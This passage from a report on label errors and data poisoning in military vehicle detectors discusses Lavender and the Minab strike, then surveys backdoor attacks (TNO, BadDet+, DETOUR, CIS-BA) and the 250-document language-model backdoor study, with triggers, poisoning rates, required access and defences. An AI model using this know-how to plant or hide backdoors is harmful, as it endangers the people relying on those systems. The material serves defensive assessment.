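| KITTI (streets) | 57.4 / 2.4 | 18.1 / 5.5 | 2.6 / 1.2 |
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 44.1 / 7.3 | 21.0 / 9.5 | 0.7 / 0.3 |
| Pascal VOC (everyday photographs) | 11.6 / 2.4 | 7.0 / 4.1 | 0.2 / 0.1 |

The researchers conclude that missing labels are the main problem, which is true of the first figures. Among the larger, clearer objects, however, badly placed boxes outnumber missing labels in three of the four datasets. An army labelling footage from high altitude, where vehicles are small, should therefore worry most about unlabelled objects. For a drone on its final approach, when the target fills much of the picture, the placement of the box may matter more.

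Some missing labels are deliberate. KITTI's creators left some areas unlabelled and marked them "don't care". This is harmless if engineers exclude those areas from training, but if they forget, the model is trained to treat every vehicle there as background.

Wrong class labels are also unlikely to be as rare in military data, because most people can tell a car from a bicycle but fewer can tell a tank from a self-propelled howitzer.

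### What the errors do to a detector

A small mistake in placing a box matters most when the object is small. The lorry in the satellite image covers 20 by 8 pixels. If the annotator's box is off by two pixels in each direction, it overlaps the correct box by 51%, just above the usual 50% threshold. If it is off by three pixels across and two down, the overlap is 47%, and a detector that found the lorry perfectly would be marked wrong. For a vehicle ten times as long and wide, a mistake of two pixels in each direction leaves an overlap of 93%.

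Badly placed boxes also harm training. *FMG-Det* (2025) cites earlier research that found such boxes lowered a detector's overall performance more than wrong class labels did. Researchers usually add the errors artificially in such experiments, because few datasets have both flawed labels for training and clean ones for testing.

A missing label teaches the model that a real vehicle is background. With the negative-logarithm penalty, the average penalty is lowest when the score equals the share of similar examples that carry the label. If 40% of similar-looking vehicles have no box, the best score for all of them is 0.6. An operator who hides detections below 0.7 would then see none of them.

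Missing labels in the test set make a good detector look less accurate than it is. Suppose a detector draws 100 boxes, and 80 are on real vehicles. If annotators overlooked 10 of those vehicles, the tester will count only 70 boxes as correct and report a precision of 70% instead of 80%. Penquitt and colleagues found that correcting the labels changed detectors' scores considerably but left their ranking largely the same. Imperfect test labels may therefore be good enough for choosing between two products, but not for deciding whether either one meets a required standard.

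Software can help find labelling errors. *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (2026) added errors to 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels in four farming datasets. At the 5% error rate, its method typically recognised more than 90% of missing and spurious boxes, though it had more trouble with misplaced ones. The method's lead over an existing one grew from 6–8 percentage points at the 5% error rate to 10–12 at 20%.

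Real labelling errors are harder to find than artificial ones. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025), which trains a model on simulated errors, says that these probably do not cover every kind that people make. When Penquitt and colleagues tested current methods on real errors, the methods missed many and raised many false alarms, although they had done well on artificial ones. An army can use such software to decide which labels to check first, but if the software finds no errors, that does not prove the labels are right.

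### Random and systematic errors

Suppose 20% of the tanks in a training set are labelled "lorry". If the errors are random, the scores that best fit the labels are 0.8 for "tank" and 0.2 for "lorry" for any tank. With enough images, the model will still choose the right class, but with less confidence.

If the mislabelled tanks are instead all the ones in snow, the best score for "tank" in snow is 0, and the model will call every one of them a lorry. An audit would report the same 20% error rate in both cases. Collecting more images with the same mistake would make the model more certain of the wrong answer. (For the same reason, someone who mislabelled data deliberately would probably not choose the labels at random.)

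Faulty equipment can also cause systematic errors. *Mitigating the Impact of Prominent Position Shift in Drone-based RGBT Object Detection* (2025) deals with drones that carry a colour camera and a thermal one. When the two pictures do not line up, boxes drawn on one are out of place on the other. Most methods for handling bad labels rely on having plenty of good ones to learn from, but here every label for the second sensor is off. Two annotators checking the boxes against the first picture would not find the error.

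An assessor should sort the errors an audit finds by season, sensor, class and annotator, because thirty errors spread over the whole dataset are much less worrying than thirty from one thermal camera.

### Auditing 1,000 labels

Suppose auditors choose 1,000 labels at random from a set of 100,000 and find that 30 are wrong. The best estimate of the error rate is 3%, but another sample would have given a slightly different figure. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which Penquitt and colleagues also used:

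[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the error rate in the sample, n is the number of labels checked, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.03 and n = 1,000, the interval runs from 2.1% to 4.3%. The full set therefore probably contains between 2,100 and 4,300 wrong labels.

The calculation assumes that the labels are independent. If the auditors had picked 50 video clips and checked 20 labels in each, and errors in the same clip had a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size would be about 149. The interval would widen to between 1.2% and 7.1%.

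Checking a sample of labels also cannot reveal missed objects, because they have no labels. To find them, auditors have to search randomly chosen whole images for vehicles, preferably before seeing the existing boxes.

As with miss rates, the average error rate can hide a very high one for a rare class. Suppose the 1,000 labels include 990 for common vehicles, of which 24 are wrong, and 10 for air defence launchers, of which 6 are wrong. The overall error rate is still 3%, but it is 2.4% for common vehicles and 60% for launchers. With only 10 launchers in the sample, the 95% interval for launchers runs from 31% to 83%, so the auditors can tell that the launcher labels are bad but can't estimate their error rate precisely.

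People checking the labels should take a separate sample from each class that matters. If they checked 300 launcher labels and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that the error rate for that class was below about 1%. Such a sample is useful for measuring honest mistakes, but finding a few deliberately altered images takes other methods.

### Finding out what was really there

In war, auditors don't have the log of vehicle positions that an exercise provides. They usually can't visit the site either, and the vehicle may have moved or burned before anyone looks again. Much of what they call ground truth is therefore another judgment based on a different image.

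Strike reports can supply labels, but a crew that reports destroying a tank may have hit a decoy or an old wreck. Later assessment can correct such mistakes if somebody carries it out. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) describes a three-stage process. The first two stages cover basic questions, such as whether a strike hit its intended target. In the third, analysts review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. By early July 2026, nobody had ordered the third stage for a US strike on a school in Iran that February. A US official said that a separate investigation had replaced it. If a strike that drew so much public attention can go months without the usual review, an ordinary strike on a suspected lorry may never get one.

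Ukraine awards crews points only for verified strikes, so crews have a reason to document what they hit, and someone outside the crew has to look at the video. Suppose crews submit 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, and reviewers reject 40 of the false claims and 50 of the true ones. Of the 910 claims that remain, 10 are false, so the review cuts the error rate from 5% to 1.1%.

But the points also affect what gets into the record. Crews have little reason to submit footage of failed attacks, decoys they recognised in time, or civilian vans they left alone. If a tank earns more points than a lorry, crews may look harder for tanks, and claim the higher-scoring class when a wreck is hard to identify. Reviewers who see only the crew's own video may not catch this. The scheme therefore probably makes individual strike labels more accurate but the collection less representative. Engineers can use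 the verified strikes as examples of hits and damage, but they need other footage to learn what crews ignored.

### When a model's own detections become labels

An army can save a lot of work by having a detector draw the boxes and asking operators only to correct them. Suppose the detector draws 1,000 boxes and 200 are false. If operators accept all the correct boxes and reject three-quarters of the false ones, 5.9% of the accepted boxes will be wrong. If they are in a hurry and reject only a quarter of the false ones, 15.8% will be wrong.

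Annotators also tend to accept suggested labels. Penquitt and colleagues asked annotators to classify objects with and without a proposed class. For Pascal VOC and the kitchen objects in COCO, the proposal made annotators more likely to choose that class, but in KITTI the effect was weak or absent. The researchers link the difference partly to how ambiguous the objects look. A statistical correction reduced the bias by up to about half. Vehicles under nets are also ambiguous, so an army should expect the effect there, though it can't infer the size of the effect from images of kitchen objects.

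Vehicles that the detector misses return to the training set as background, so retraining could make the model worse at finding the vehicles it already tends to miss. Suppose a detector finds 80% of vehicles in the open and 40% of those under trees, and operators add boxes for a tenth of the ones it missed. In the new training data, 82% of vehicles in the open will have a box, but only 46% of those under trees. If all the vehicles under trees look alike to the model, the score that best fits the new labels is 0.46 for each of them. With a threshold of 0.5, the retrained model would show none of them, although the old one found 40%. Real vehicles vary in appearance, so a retrained model would rarely miss all of them.

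Engineers should record whether a person or a model drew each box. They should also give annotators a random share of the frames without suggested boxes and compare the results to see whether the suggestions affect the labels. Test labels should never come from the model being tested, because its errors would then be counted as correct.

### Lavender and the label "combatant"

The label "combatant", unlike "tank", records a judgement, usually based on intelligence, about what a person does and sometimes their role in an organisation.

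The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described in April 2024 as an AI-based system that the Israeli military used to identify people to kill in Gaza (Fortune, 2024). Their account relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war, according to Progressive Hub, which republished it.

The officers said that the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected. The staff found Lavender 90% accurate at identifying affiliation with Hamas, according to the version of the report on iSideWith.

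A random sample was the right method, but it measured only precision, the share of marked people who were marked correctly. If the sample was 300 people, the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 86% to 93%. Common Dreams reports that the system marked 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war. If the sample's 10% error rate held for all of them, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked, with a range of roughly 2,600 to 5,100 based on the same interval.

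Even a perfect score would not have shown that the people Lavender marked were lawful targets. Hamas also ran Gaza's civil government, and affiliation with it does not by itself make someone a lawful target. Longreads (2024) quotes the report as saying that Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups. One of +972's sources, who had worked with the team that trained the system, said the training data used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. If so, the model could have reproduced its labels accurately and still marked civilians.

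Many of the reported mistakes came from old information. One officer said that Lavender identified suspects by their phones, and that most of its mistakes happened because a suspect had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target, according to the same investigation, mainly to check that the person was male, a check that would not have caught a phone passed from one brother to another.

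The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, it denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems. The 90% figure comes from testimony about an internal check, and the military has not published the sample or the rules the checkers used.

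Lavender needs an audit even if it is called a database, because a database can also hold false or outdated entries. For any label of this kind, an assessor should ask what conduct it refers to, what evidence supports it, when someone last confirmed it, and whether the people checking it had any evidence beyond what the system used.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, US missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156 dead, including 120 pupils. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

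There is strong evidence that an outdated target record contributed to the strike. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found that officers created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The school building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard base next door. Just Security reports that satellite images confirmed the school was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, with a fence, bright paint and playgrounds. The Pentagon had still not published its full findings in mid-October, when Bloomberg reported that they would remain unpublished until after the November elections. The public evidence therefore comes largely from officials speaking to reporters, but several outlets agree that the record was outdated, and the satellite images support their reporting.

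An analyst flagged the change in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which retells a Los Angeles Times report. But the analyst's tool had no link to the official target database, and the correction never reached commanders. A letter from Senator Kaine's office says that the military kept revalidating the school as a target. Revalidation did not make the label more accurate if each reviewer was looking at the same old record.

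Senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency".

In September, UN-appointed experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, describes this as a finding that the United States intentionally targeted the building. The finding is consistent with the evidence of an outdated record, because a missile can hit its intended building even when the target list misidentifies that building. The experts found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, and said that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The US State Department rejected their findings.

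Reports differ more on AI's role. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributed the strike to human error. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had listed overreliance on AI among the causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article that retells the Bloomberg investigation, reports that some military staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but that it did not. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a function to Maven that looks for such inconsistencies.

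Neither account blames an object detector for mistaking a playground for a naval base. Engineers can use better training examples to fix a detector that misidentifies objects in current images, but retraining Maven's detectors would not have changed the database record for Minab. When a record was once right but is now out of date, somebody has to look at the site again and correct the entry.

Target records go out of date even if every one was right at first. If 2% of sites changed use each year, about 13% of the records would be wrong after seven years, the reported age of the imagery used for the Minab strike. Each record therefore needs to show when someone last observed the site, as well as when someone last approved the entry. Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* cites a former defence official who said analysts might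 not review an entry again until the military considers a strike.

A stale record can also produce a badly trained model. If engineers label satellite images automatically by matching them to a target database, and the database still lists a school as a military site, a new picture of the school can enter the training set with the wrong label, even if the image is sharp and the box around the building is in exactly the right place.

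## How an adversary can corrupt training data

An adversary can deliberately introduce the same kinds of labeling errors that honest mistakes and outdated records cause, and can choose the images in which they do the most harm. The damage depends largely on where the adversary gains access, which can give control of anything from a few labels to the whole model.

### Points of entry

| Point of entry | Access the adversary needs | What the adversary can change |
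|---|---|---|
| Public datasets and websites | An internet connection, and luck in having the material collected | Images, and any labels that come with them |
| Pretrained models | A way to get the army or its supplier to download the model | Everything about how the model learned |
| Labelling contractors | A job as an annotator, or a stolen login | Labels on the images assigned to that person |
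| Stored files | Permission to write to the storage system, or a break-in | Images, labels and records, including ones that auditors have already approved |
| Insiders on the engineering team | A trusted employee | Data, software and possibly the tests |
| Staged scenes | A place that the army's cameras will film | What appears in the footage, but not its labels |

Armies can't easily avoid using public datasets or pretrained models. Developing military detectors without them is extremely slow and sometimes impossible, as Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) point out in the TNO study *AutoDetect*. Hershkovitz (2026) concludes in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a report for the Israeli research institute INSS, that an adversary can therefore influence a classified model without breaking into a classified network.

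Adding material to a public source takes little skill. The benchmark of drone footage drew on Telegram, X and YouTube, where either side in a war can post, though an adversary cannot control which clips the collectors choose. Corrections can also come too late. Hershkovitz describes how a false edit to Wikipedia can remain in downloaded copies long after someone has fixed the live page.

An adversary can supply a corrupted pretrained model without access to the army's data. They can train the model however they like and publish it, sometimes under a name almost identical to that of a well-known model. An army that downloads it receives only the weights, so it has no training images to inspect.

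An annotator has much less power. Hershkovitz suggests that 3 to 5% of annotators, or about four to six people on a labelling team of 125, could significantly change how a model behaves if they acted together. However, the estimate rests partly on studies of careless workers on a crowdsourcing website, and not on tests of object detectors.

Someone who can write to the stored files can change images and labels after the audit. They can also alter the software that crops or compresses the images, which affects every image it processes. An insider on the engineering team can combine several of these methods and may be able to change the tests that would expose the damage.

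An adversary can stage a scene without access to the army's computers. If it expects the army's drones to fly over a certain road, it can park decoys there, and some of the footage may end up in the next training set. Liezenga and colleagues suggest that an adversary could also attach printed patterns to buildings or vehicles that the army is likely to film, but they tested only patterns they had added to images digitally.

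A decoy corrupts the training data only if annotators mistake it for a real vehicle, and the enemy can't choose the labels or know which frames the engineers will keep. The risk is greatest for rare vehicles. Twelve pictures of a decoy would hardly matter among 3,000 images of a common tank, but they would make up 30% of the 40 images that an army might have of a new air defence vehicle.

An adversary can mislead a model by staging the scenes that drones record, even if every label is correct. If the drones record only trucks with the same marking, the model may learn to rely on that marking and do worse on trucks without it.

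### Degrading a model, causing a chosen error, planting a backdoor

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu et al., 2025), a survey, divides poisoning attacks by their goal. Some aim to make the model worse at everything, for example by swapping labels at random throughout the dataset. This takes many false labels, because a model can tolerate some random error, and an ordinary test will usually reveal the damage. The attack could still be worthwhile if the army then needed three months to relabel the data during a war.

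Other attacks are meant to cause one specific error, such as missing a particular type of launcher. If that type were rare, overall recall would barely change, but measuring recall for it separately would reveal the problem at once.

A backdoored model can pass even a test that covers every class, season and sensor, as long as the trigger is absent. Hershkovitz warns that the trigger could be something that appears only in wartime, such as a pattern on enemy vehicles, so no peacetime test would include it. But the attacker must succeed twice, first by corrupting the training and later by getting the trigger in front of the camera, at a distance and angle from which the model can recognise it.

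### False labels and altered images

Attacks also differ in what the attacker changes. The simplest method is to falsify an image's label without altering the image, for example by labelling a tank as a lorry or deleting the tank's bounding box. Honest annotators miss so many objects that a few missing boxes would give an auditor little reason to suspect an attack.

Alternatively, the attacker can alter the image and leave the correct label in place. A person still sees a tank labelled "tank" and approves it. But the model learns from all the pixels, including details people don't notice, and can come to associate the attacker's addition with the class on the label. Checking labels against images, however carefully, won't find this kind of attack. Most backdoor attacks change both the image and the label, according to the survey.

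Liezenga and colleagues warn that attacks with correct labels would be much more dangerous than the one they tested, if somebody adapted them from image classification to object detection. At least one such attack already existed. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) tested a 2023 method that tries to make objects disappear from a detector's output without changing any labels. It succeeded 32 to 38% of the time across three detectors, and a modified version succeeded 55 to 80% of the time. The modified version also damaged the detectors' ordinary performance, in the worst case lowering mean average precision from 50.4 to 38.5, a drop that a routine test would reveal.

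### TNO's attack on a military detector

The TNO study is valuable because hardly any other public research on poisoning uses military vehicles. The researchers collected 1,456 images from the internet, containing 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks. They used these images to adapt two pretrained detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10.

For the attack, the researchers added a small coloured patch to a share of the training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". They then added the patch to all the test images and measured the attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts in which the detector wrongly classified something as a military truck. They repeated this with nine patch sizes.

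They also measured each poisoned detector's F1 score on clean images. This score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), so a detector with 67% precision and 80% recall has an F1 score of 73%.

| Detector | Training images altered | Attack success, lowest to highest | Average attack success | F1 score on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | – | – | 94.2% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3–28.9% | 21.9% | 77.4–86.0% |
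| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0–52.2% | 42.6% | 62.0–75.1% |
| YOLOv10 | None | – | – | 94.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 7.6% | 87.9–92.2% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 23.1% | 79.9–86.1% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 42.7% | 64.6–76.7% |

At a poisoning rate of 20%, which the researchers tried only on YOLOv10, the attack worked at most one time in ten. At 30%, one patch size gave an outlying success rate of 39.4%, while the other eight gave between 17.3% and 24.0%. The highest success rate, 52.2%, came from a YOLOv3 model whose F1 score on clean images had fallen from 94.2% to 71.5%. An army would be unlikely to accept such a model, even if it didn't suspect an attack.

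Liezenga and colleagues conclude that military detectors are vulnerable to this attack, but that the attack is still underdeveloped. It puts false labels on a fifth or more of the images, and someone would probably discover these by looking through the data or testing the model on correctly labelled images.

### Why the false labels may have done most of the work

A backdoor should make the detector call a tank a truck only when the patch is present. In the TNO tests, the detectors often called objects trucks at about the same rate in clean and patched images, and sometimes at a higher rate in clean ones. Patch size also had no clear effect. Both results suggest that the detectors learned little about the patch and that the incorrect labels caused the errors.

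This explanation could account for the rise in average attack success from about 8% to 43% when the poisoning rate doubled from 20% to 40%. As with random labelling mistakes, a detector that ignores the patch will usually still choose "tank" when 20% of the tanks in its training data are labelled "truck". At 40%, the scores that best fit the labels are 0.6 for "tank" and 0.4 for "truck". That gap is small enough for an odd angle or shadow to change the detector's choice, so it will get many tanks wrong with or without a patch.

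The part of the error that the trigger causes is

trigger effect = share called "truck" with the patch − share called "truck" without it.

If a detector mistakes 43 of 100 tanks for trucks when they have the patch, and 40 of the same 100 when they don't, the attack success rate is 43%, but the patch accounts for only 3 percentage points. Liezenga and colleagues describe the errors on images without the patch in words but don't give a rate for each test, so readers can't calculate how much the patch contributed. Training another detector on the same false labels without any patches would help to measure the patch's effect.

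Such a small dataset can show that an attack is possible, but it can't give a reliable success rate for military detectors in general. If the test set had 150 images, an attack success rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, before allowing for differences between training runs. The highest of the study's nine results, which headlines might quote, is also likely to be inflated by chance.

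Most of the images also show large vehicles photographed from the ground, unlike most drone footage. The researchers added the patches digitally, and a printed pattern on a real vehicle might work less well when seen from 100 metres up in poor light.

The attack may not stay this weak with more data. With YOLOv3 and a 30% poisoning rate, the attack's original developers reported success rates of 48.5% on COCO (328,000 photographs) and 75.7% on VOC2007 (9,963 photographs). TNO's best result with the same detector and poisoning rate was 28.9%. Success was higher on both of the larger datasets than on TNO's, but it was highest on the medium-sized one, so size alone doesn't explain the differences.

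### Newer attacks and the access they assume

Several attacks published since the TNO study report success rates above 90%. Most of them also give the attacker much more control.

Dunnett and colleagues first showed that older results could overstate how well an attack worked. The attack that TNO adapted comes from a family called BadDet. Another version is meant to make a detector give an object the wrong class. On COCO, that version had an attack success rate above 99% on all three detectors. But a detector can draw two boxes around one object, and in 45 to 76% of cases it also found the object under its correct class. An operator would then see one box marked "tank" and another marked "truck" on the same vehicle, which is confusing but much less useful to an enemy than replacing the correct label.

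Dunnett and colleagues' own attack, BadDet+, cut this figure to between 2 and 3% and kept the success rate above 97%, but the attacker has to change the training process as well as the data. They argue that poisoning the data alone is unreliable against object detectors, and that older attacks still had failures even after a large increase in the poisoning rate. They consider control of the training process realistic because companies often rent outside computers for training or start from somebody else's pretrained model.

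In *DETOUR* (April 2026), Liu, Qiao and colleagues make the same assumption. Their attacker is a malicious supplier who trains the whole model and puts it online for others to use. They tested six goals, including making objects vanish, changing their class and filling the picture with objects that aren't there. The attack success rate averaged 94%, ranging from 83% for one kind of misclassification to 100% for inventing objects. Performance on clean images fell by about 2 points on average, but by nearly 8 for one goal.

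DETOUR also addresses a weakness of earlier backdoors, which become less reliable when the trigger moves from its position in training. BadNets, an older attack, succeeded 94% of the time when the trigger was in the same corner of the picture as in training, but averaged only 21% across the whole picture. DETOUR averaged 91%. This matters for drones because a vehicle can appear anywhere in the frame. However, the main tests used triggers pasted into photographs, so the figures don't show how well the attack would work on an object in a field.

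The attacker in DETOUR poisons 30% or 70% of the training data, depending on the goal. Such rates would be unrealistic for someone sneaking images into an army's own collection, but they are much less of an obstacle for a supplier, because the buyer never sees the data. The poisoning rate is therefore a useful measure of an attack's difficulty only where the defender can inspect the training set.

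*CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs far less access, in which the attacker changes only the labels and can't alter the images or the training process. The trigger is an arrangement of two ordinary objects that already appears in some of the images. The researchers falsified labels in 1,779 of COCO's 118,287 training images, or 1.5%, and report success rates above 97% on videos they filmed themselves in varied light, from different angles and at distances of up to 17 metres.

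This is strong evidence that a poisoning attack on a detector can succeed with less than TNO's 20%. One likely reason is that the trigger in CIS-BA was part of the scene around the target, while TNO's patch was in the corner of the image, often far from any vehicle. The detector in CIS-BA also had thousands of examples to learn from.

The attack assumes that an army or company hires outsiders to label its images, but the attacker still needs access to the entire dataset to search the labels and change those on images with the right arrangement. If 125 annotators share the images at random, each of them will see about 14 of the 1,779. A single corrupt annotator therefore could not carry out the attack, but a manager at the labelling company who handles the finished files could. The attack also fails if the right arrangement appears in fewer than about 0.9% of the images, because the attacker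 can't add more.

### The 250-document result

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that a small, roughly constant number of poisoned training documents could plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. People often cite this result as evidence that any AI system is easy to poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the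 smallest.

The percentages in the paper are correct. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words), so 250 of them contained 420,000. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used to train the smallest.

The team also tested the attack while adapting existing language models, which is closer to what an army does with a pretrained detector. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 again made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

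The figure of 250 poisoned documents for language models doesn't apply to images, however. An object on a battlefield looks different from each angle and distance, unlike a phrase in a text, so a detector needs more varied examples to recognise it. The detector also has to learn something harder than producing gibberish, because it must make one specific mistake while still finding and classifying everything else in the picture. At TNO's 20% poisoning rate, up to 291 of the 1,456 images had false labels, yet the attack succeeded at most 10% of the time.

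The number of poisoned examples could still matter more than their share for detectors, but Souly and colleagues tested only text models, so their results don't show whether it does. CIS-BA needed about 0.9% of COCO's training images, or roughly 1,100. At that share, an attacker would have to falsify labels in 45,000 of the 5 million frames in Ukraine's Avengers dataset, but if the number is what matters, 1,100 frames (0.02%) might be enough.

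Anthropic calls the behaviour low-stakes and considers it unclear whether the pattern holds even for larger language models or more harmful behaviour. Further training on clean text gradually weakened another backdoor the team tested, and the team did not show that any of its backdoors would survive the further training that companies normally give a model before release.

### How realistic the threat is

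In April 2024 Jennifer Swanson, the US Army's software acquisition chief, said she did not think the army's data was poisoned at the time, but that the army had to understand the threat before it fought a major power. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*, she worried less about chatbots, which the army could train on trusted data behind a firewall, than about algorithms that soldiers would use for battlefield decisions. The army had asked about a hundred companies how to keep such systems both secure and up to date, and she said hardly anybody had an answer.

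Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should secretly poison its adversaries' training data and must expect them to do the same. He considers the United States especially exposed because it relies on public, commercial and foreign datasets. He also argues that poisoning data costs much less than detecting it, and that an army that mistrusts its targeting algorithms might go back to less efficient human decision-making. Hershkovitz adds that suspicion of poisoning alone can make leaders slow their decisions, overrule their systems or abandon them.

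Conti's article is a legal and strategic argument and reports no experiments. He writes that recruiting an engineer who works for the adversary is the surest method, but also the hardest and riskiest. He concedes that checks on data sources and monitoring of models make a sustained campaign difficult.

Poisoning may not be practical against well-guarded data. Liezenga and colleagues note that military data and cameras are under strict security. They also found no reliable rule for choosing the patch size and poisoning rate, so an attacker would have to experiment, presumably without access to the army's model and without being noticed. Anthropic describes poisoning as somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned examples before the defender examines the data and the model. It considers access to the training data a bigger obstacle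 for attackers than the number of poisoned examples they need.

An enemy also has easier ways to fool a detector than poisoning its training data. Foliage was the most effective disguise in TNO's camouflage experiment, and a crew can cut branches without knowing anything about the model. Poisoning makes more sense when the enemy wants something camouflage can't achieve, such as a model that works normally for years and then fails on a particular day.

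The two sides disagree mainly about how well armies guard everything that goes into a model, and less about the attacks themselves. For chatbots, Swanson proposes using a trusted dataset in a secure environment. That would block many of the attacks, but it would do little against tampering in a pretrained model downloaded before the secure work began, or against decoys in the army's own footage. A detector built on a model of unknown origin deserves more suspicion than one an army trained from scratch on its own recordings, even if both have passed the same tests.

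A laboratory success rate assumes that every earlier step of the attack has worked. Suppose a hostile supplier has a one in five chance of getting its model adopted, the backdoor has an even chance of surviving the army's further training of the model, and the trigger has an even chance of being clearly visible on camera. A 94% success rate then falls to about 5% (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.94). These figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones. Even 5% could be too high for a model that an army installs on every drone it owns, because one backdoor would affect all of them at once.

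None of these accounts includes a confirmed case of a poisoned military model. Hershkovitz calls data poisoning a practical method, no longer a hypothetical one, but the four cases at the front of the report are civilian: a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in 2016, the manipulation of Wikipedia and a public image dataset, a Russian-linked network of websites, and a research study on drug doses. The lack of a reported military case is weak evidence that none has happened, because an army that discovered a backdoor would probably keep it secret, and an army might not know about a backdoor that had not yet been triggered.

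## Protecting data and searching for tampering

No single defence reliably prevents poisoning, as Hershkovitz concludes, so an army needs several, each able to stop attacks that others miss. They appear below in roughly the order they would apply to a new image.

| Defence | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict sources | Strangers who post images or models and wait for someone to download them | Tampering at an approved supplier, and scenes staged for the army's own cameras |
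| Record provenance | Files of unknown origin, and confusion over which models used a bad batch | False entries by whoever keeps the record |
| Hash and sign files | Changes made after signing | Anything that was wrong before signing |
| Separate duties | One corrupt employee | Several who work together |
| Control access | Outsiders, and staff with no reason to change the data | People whose job is to change it |
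| Quarantine new data | Tampering that comes to light during the wait | Tampering that nobody has reason to suspect |
| Screen new data | Alterations that look unusual to the software | Alterations that look ordinary |
| Train with robust methods | A few examples with an outsized effect on the model | Larger or better disguised groups |
| Inspect the finished model | Some backdoors, including those in downloaded models | Triggers unlike the ones inspectors search for |
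| Keep a clean version | A long outage once the army discovers tampering | Tampering that nobody discovers |

Much of the work of protecting training data is ordinary computer security. NSA (2025) released joint guidance on 22 May 2025 that, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), identifies three main risks: weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift. The guidance recommends controls for four phases of an AI system's life. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), from the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, encourages arms manufacturers and owners of national security systems to review the guidance but does not oblige them to follow it. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, part of the annual defence act, the U.S. Congress has since required the Defense Department to adopt a security policy for its AI.

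Restricting sources gives limited protection, because few armies can do without public datasets and pretrained models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes it as impractical for any one organisation to vet such material fully. Engineers can at least check that a model comes from the intended publisher, not one with a nearly identical name, and compare the file's hash with the one on the publisher's site. These checks protect them from impostors, but not from a dishonest publisher.

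Hershkovitz wants government agencies to require provenance records when a dataset or model is created, not only when somebody is about to use it. For the drone image of the infantry fighting vehicle, the record would include the camera, the unit, the time and place, the annotator, every later edit, and every model trained on the image. Much of this information is impossible to reconstruct a year later.

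### What a signature proves

To sign a file, a computer calculates the file's hash and combines it with the signer's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. A hash alone gives less protection, because an intruder who can replace an image can often replace the hash stored beside it.

Engineers should also sign a list of the hashes of all files in the dataset. Otherwise an intruder could delete every picture of a tank in snow without invalidating any signatures. Legitimate edits change the hash too, so software that crops or compresses an image has to sign the new file and record which original it came from.

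Annotators can sign their labels as they submit them. If a manager later falsified the 1,779 labels in the CIS-BA attack, none of them would have a valid annotator's signature.

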